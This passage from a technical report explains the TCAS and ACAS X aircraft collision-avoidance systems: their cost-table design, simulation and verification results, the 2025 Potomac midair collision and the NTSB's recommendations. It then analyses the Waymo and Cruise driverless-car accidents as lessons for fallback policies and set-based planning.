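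Simulations suggest that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and their pilots obey. But it plans for a single predicted future, and pilots sometimes do something else. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew received an advisory to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because a controller had told them to. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) notes that reversing the second crew's advisory to a climb would have prevented the collision.

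TCAS also gives many warnings when nothing is wrong. About half the resolution advisories that Kochenderfer and colleagues counted over several years in the United States involved aircraft deliberately flying 500 ft apart in altitude. Another 12% occurred during approaches to parallel runways.

### A table of costs computed in advance

ACAS X is a family of newer systems whose designers treated collision avoidance as a POMDP. The version for airliners is ACAS Xa. Its designers first solve an easier problem, in which the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly. The state has five parts:

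- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft;
- the vertical speed of the aircraft carrying the system;
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, the "intruder";
- the previous advisory;
- the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

The last part reduces all horizontal motion to a single number, which keeps the problem small enough to solve. The 2012 design needed as many as 10 million states. A desktop computer could solve the problem in about 10 minutes, and the resulting table took up about 300 MB.

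The table gives a cost Q for each advisory a in each state s. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, has a very large cost. Giving an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it has a small one. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost and T is the transition probability. The table therefore accounts for every possible future, weighted by its probability, without listing each one.

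#### Sensor error

The true state is uncertain in flight, so ACAS X keeps a weighted set of possible states. Once a second, it updates this set and uses the QMDP shortcut, which selects the advisory with the lowest average cost in the table across those weighted states.

Suppose the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and the sensors cannot determine whether it is slightly above or below. The costs in this table are invented to show the calculation.

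| Choice | Cost if intruder is above | Cost if intruder is below | Average if 55% likely to be above | Average if 95% likely to be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory yet | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Climb | 50 | 5 | 29.8 | 47.8 |
| Descend | 5 | 50 | 25.3 | 7.3 |

A system that acted on the most probable state would tell the pilot to descend in both cases. Averaging the costs over the possible states delays the advisory until the readings favour one side more strongly. QMDP doesn't account for the value of gathering information, but this does little harm here because the sensors take new readings every second whichever advisory the pilot receives.

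The optimised table also contains delays of its own. Even when both positions are known, the aircraft may drift up or down before they meet, so it can be better to wait to see which ends up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay.

#### Pilot response

The ACAS X optimisation allows for slow pilots by modelling the pilot's delay with a geometric distribution, in which a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting to respond in each second. If the average delay were five seconds, that chance would be 20%, and 11% of pilots would still not have responded after ten seconds.

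The model also allows for fast pilot responses. In a simplified version where every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the best policy gives no new advisory in the last five seconds before a collision, because the pilot could not act in time. Once the model includes some probability of quicker responses, a late advisory becomes worthwhile.

#### Needless alerts

The size of the alert penalty determines how cautious the system is. If the penalty is 1 for an alert and 10,000 for a near-collision, an alert that would certainly prevent the near-collision is worth giving whenever the risk is above 0.01%. Raising the alert penalty to 10 would raise that threshold to 0.1%. Choosing the system's penalties took 15 months of testing and adjustment, with advice from regulators, manufacturers and pilots.

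Designers can also have the system add costs while it is running, for requirements that are hard to include in the model. Katz and colleagues give the example of discouraging "descend" advisories close to the ground. These costs can override an otherwise optimal table.

### How much safer is ACAS Xa in simulation?

Near-collisions are too rare to measure in test flights, so developers simulate encounters between aircraft. They base the simulations on statistical models of real radar tracks, including nine months of data covering much of the continental United States.

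In the 2012 simulations, an early version of ACAS X reduced near-collision risk by almost half and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it gave over a third more alerts during approaches to parallel runways, because the model used to optimise it did not include such approaches, and two aircraft flying side by side towards separate runways looked like a developing collision. This is a mild form of the missing-transition problem in shields, because it caused needless alerts instead of accidents.

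Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give results for a later version:

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision risk, model of US airspace | 6.0 million | 0.0218% | 0.0174% | 20% |
| Near-collision risk, largest set | 75.2 million | 0.0436% | 0.0363% | 17% |
| Near-collision risk, most dangerous set | 100,000 | 4.11% | 1.87% | 54% |
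| Number of alerts | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Number of reversed advisories | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The safety gain depends heavily on the choice of encounters. It was 54% in the set where TCAS failed most often, but only about a fifth in the two larger sets. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites more recent official studies, published in 2021, in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65%.

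The clearest benefit is therefore fewer alerts. If pilots become more willing to obey the alerts that remain, the real safety gain could exceed 20%. A simulation cannot measure that effect, because its designers must set in advance how often pilots obey.

#### Searching for the remaining failures

Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for the most likely ways a prototype of ACAS X could fail. The learning algorithm controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no advisory to follow. They rewarded the algorithm for causing a near-collision and penalized it for making the pilots fly in improbable ways.

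The search started from 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the algorithm then looked for the worst outcome, so this is not a failure rate. The failures are useful because they have recognisable causes. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb while above the intruder began the climb from below it. In others, the pilot flew the wrong way before obeying.

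The simulated sensors had no noise, and every simulated pilot eventually obeyed the advisory. The search therefore could not find failures caused by a bad altitude reading or by a crew ignoring the advisory, as one crew did at Überlingen.

#### What formal verification covered

A proof could rule out failures that no search has found, but the complete ACAS X table is too complicated to check directly. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, put the number of cases at half a trillion or more, so they instead prove that regions around the aircraft are safe. If an advisory keeps the aircraft inside such a region no matter how the pilot carries it out, no near-collision can occur.

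Earlier proofs assumed the intruder flew in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre independently, even in ways that make a collision more likely. They prove that the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision if the encounter starts in a safe region and the intruder manoeuvres within stated limits. No such proof would be possible without those limits, because a more agile intruder could always catch up.

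Like a shield, the proof covers every possible action of the other aircraft, however unlikely. It applies to a mathematical model of the advisories and the aircraft's true motion. It does not show that the full table always chooses a safe advisory, or that the software and sensors on a particular aircraft work correctly.

### Approved but not installed

Developers flew ACAS Xa through 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, then operated it across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic advisories and tracking. The US standards body RTCA accepted it in 2018.

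European regulators did not recognise the ACAS Xa standard until March 2025. Before then, Boeing and Airbus were unwilling to install a system they could not certify for European airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped approving new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa. According to the NTSB, no ACAS Xa system was in operation when it completed its report in January 2026.

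In AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, Cam Morast of the manufacturer ACSS expects ACAS Xa to enter use between 2035 and 2040. Current rules require it only on completely new aircraft types, not on new aircraft built to an existing design. ACSS hopes to certify ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, in 2027 and ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, in about 2029.

The evidence that ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS comes almost entirely from simulation. Accident reports can show only how TCAS, the older system, performs.

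### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

The jet's TCAS detected the helicopter and worked as designed. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, reports that the crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. They received no instruction to climb or descend because TCAS does not give resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 ft. Airlines train pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew had to look for the helicopter.

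#### Why the instruction was switched off

When engineers first developed TCAS, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft that were landing. They stopped these false alarms by switching off the advisories below set altitudes near the ground. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, so TCAS could now ignore most waiting aircraft without ignoring helicopters. The NTSB notes that nobody adjusted the cut-off altitudes to take advantage of this.

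As a hypothetical example, suppose that of 1,000 low-altitude advisories, 990 were caused by aircraft on the ground, 9 by aircraft passing safely in the air, and 1 by an aircraft on a collision course. Only 0.1% of the advisories would be needed. If the system ignored aircraft on the ground, it would give ten advisories, and 10% would be needed. That change could turn a sensible rule into a mistake.

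There would probably have been time to act. If a pilot in level flight is instructed to climb 15 seconds before a collision and responds after five seconds, the aircraft takes about three seconds to reach a climb of 1,500 ft per minute at the standard acceleration, then climbs at that rate for the remaining seven. It ends up about 210 ft higher, roughly twice the vertical distance that defines a near-collision. This calculation leaves out the jet's descent and the helicopter's motion, so it does not prove that an instruction would have saved the flight.

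The traffic advisory could also have been more helpful. Its spoken message was just "Traffic, Traffic", so the pilots had to look at a display to locate the other aircraft. That display usually does not show which way the traffic is heading, because TCAS cannot measure direction precisely enough. Pilots also may not know when to expect a resolution advisory. When investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving these advisories, only one answered correctly.

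#### Would the newer system have helped?

Investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa on the jet. The traffic advisory came 8 seconds earlier, which would have given the crew about 28 seconds to look for the helicopter. But ACAS Xa has the same cut-off altitudes as TCAS, and these override the output of its lookup table, so it would not have told the crew to manoeuvre either.

When the investigators lowered the cut-off to 300 ft, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. In a separate simulation, they gave the helicopter a development version of ACAS Xr without changing the jet's system, and the risk fell by more than 50%.

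The 90% figure applies to the circumstances of this accident and does not count additional false alarms. A sudden instruction to climb just before landing could disrupt other traffic near the runway, and frequent false instructions could lead pilots to ignore real ones. The case for a lower cut-off is strong, but designers would need to measure how often it caused unnecessary climbs across many ordinary landings.

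#### Causes outside the cockpit

According to AVweb's *NTSB DCA Midair Collision Was Preventable*, the NTSB mainly blamed the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path without procedures to keep the aircraft apart. The suppressed advisory was not the main cause of the accident. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) blames failures of safety oversight and risk management at both the FAA and the Army.

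Several other protections failed that evening. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* reports that a blocked radio transmission kept the helicopter's crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The crew believed they could see the jet. They were flying above the published altitude for their route, and the helicopter had no built-in system to warn them of other traffic.

Routing helicopters close to landing jets weakened two layers of protection, because it reduced the separation between aircraft and put their encounters at low altitudes where TCAS gives no instructions. Multiplying the failure rates of these protections as if they were independent could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

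#### The regulatory response

In a letter of 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) made 33 recommendations to the FAA. Eight concern warnings in the cockpit. They include:

- requiring ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS;
- studying whether ACAS Xa's cut-off altitudes can be lowered, and requiring the change if it is safe;
- adding the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude to the spoken traffic advisory;
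- requiring ACAS Xr on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, once its standard is ready;
- requiring aircraft in most controlled airspace to carry ADS-B In, a receiver for the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

The jet was broadcasting its own position but had no ADS-B In. The NTSB can recommend such changes, but they take effect only if the FAA or Congress acts.

The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but it failed in the House of Representatives, which passed the ALERT Act in March 2026. According to AIN, the two chambers are negotiating a combined version. The ALERT Act would require many aircraft to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031. It would also set up a committee to consider wider requirements for ACAS X, while the ROTOR Act would require the FAA to write an action plan for ACAS X. These provisions are weaker than the retrofit the NTSB recommended.

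### A child behind a double-parked SUV

In an accident much like this report's running example of the child behind the van, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation.

NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), reports that the accident happened within two blocks of the school while parents were dropping off their children. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

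The notice opens a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, the first stage in NHTSA's investigation of possible defects. It gives no speeds and no conclusion about fault. The main question is whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at that time of day. Investigators also planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they keep to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

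The published speeds come from Waymo, which said in a January 2026 statement that the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting them. The company also said that, according to its model of human driving, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If those figures are right, the car's quick braking probably made the injuries less severe. But the comparison covers only how quickly a driver reacts once the child appears, whereas NHTSA is mainly asking how fast the car should have been going beforehand. An attentive driver might have slowed down earlier, on seeing children and double-parked cars outside a school.

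The car could have stopped in time if it had been travelling slightly slower. For a given braking force and distance, braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Here the reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253 mph², so a car starting at √253, or about 16 mph, could have stopped just before reaching the same point. The actual margin depends on the exact speeds and on how the child moved.

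### A fallback that caused more harm

Many of the methods in earlier sections rely on a fallback policy, such as stopping or leaving the road, when something goes wrong. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that a fallback can be dangerous. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 ft.

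Cruise told NHTSA in its November 2023 recall report that the software had classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over after a collision can be sensible because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is the wrong response when someone is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision of this kind.

Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the accident for Cruise's lawyers, found that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them as a person. A sensor under the car might have helped, but so might better use of the existing camera. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised an impact had occurred and would not have driven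 on without checking.

A set-based planner would have kept the pedestrian in its model after she disappeared from view. She was directly in front of the car just before the impact, and nothing afterwards showed that she had moved away, so the planner would have kept the space under the car as one of her possible positions. The only action that was safe for every possible position was to stay still. This requires the designer to include the space under the car in the model. A planner that represents people only as upright figures on the road around the car would rule out the possibility that she was underneath it.

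### Rates and accidents avoided

An accident investigation can find causes of failure that nobody thought to simulate, but it cannot show how often the failure happens. Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A single accident does little to narrow that tenfold range.

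Even a long record of accidents may be too short to compare two safety systems. Katz and colleagues estimate that passenger jets now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and fly more than 75 million hours a year, which is roughly one collision every nine years. Reliably detecting a 20% reduction in that rate from accidents alone would take well over a thousand years of flying with each system. The comparison between TCAS and ACAS Xa therefore depends on simulated near-collisions.

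The collision rate for jets has fallen by a factor of nearly 100 since 1970, while hours flown have grown eightfold. TCAS probably contributed, but radar, air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same period, and the overall rate does not show how many collisions each change prevented.

Aircraft with TCAS automatically broadcast a record of every resolution advisory, and regulators use these records to monitor the system between accidents. The records show how often and where pilots receive advisories. Many advisories occur when the aircraft would have passed safely anyway, so to estimate how many collisions the advisories prevented, analysts have to model what the pilots would have done without them. The Washington collision would not appear in a list of resolution advisories, because the jet's TCAS never gave one.
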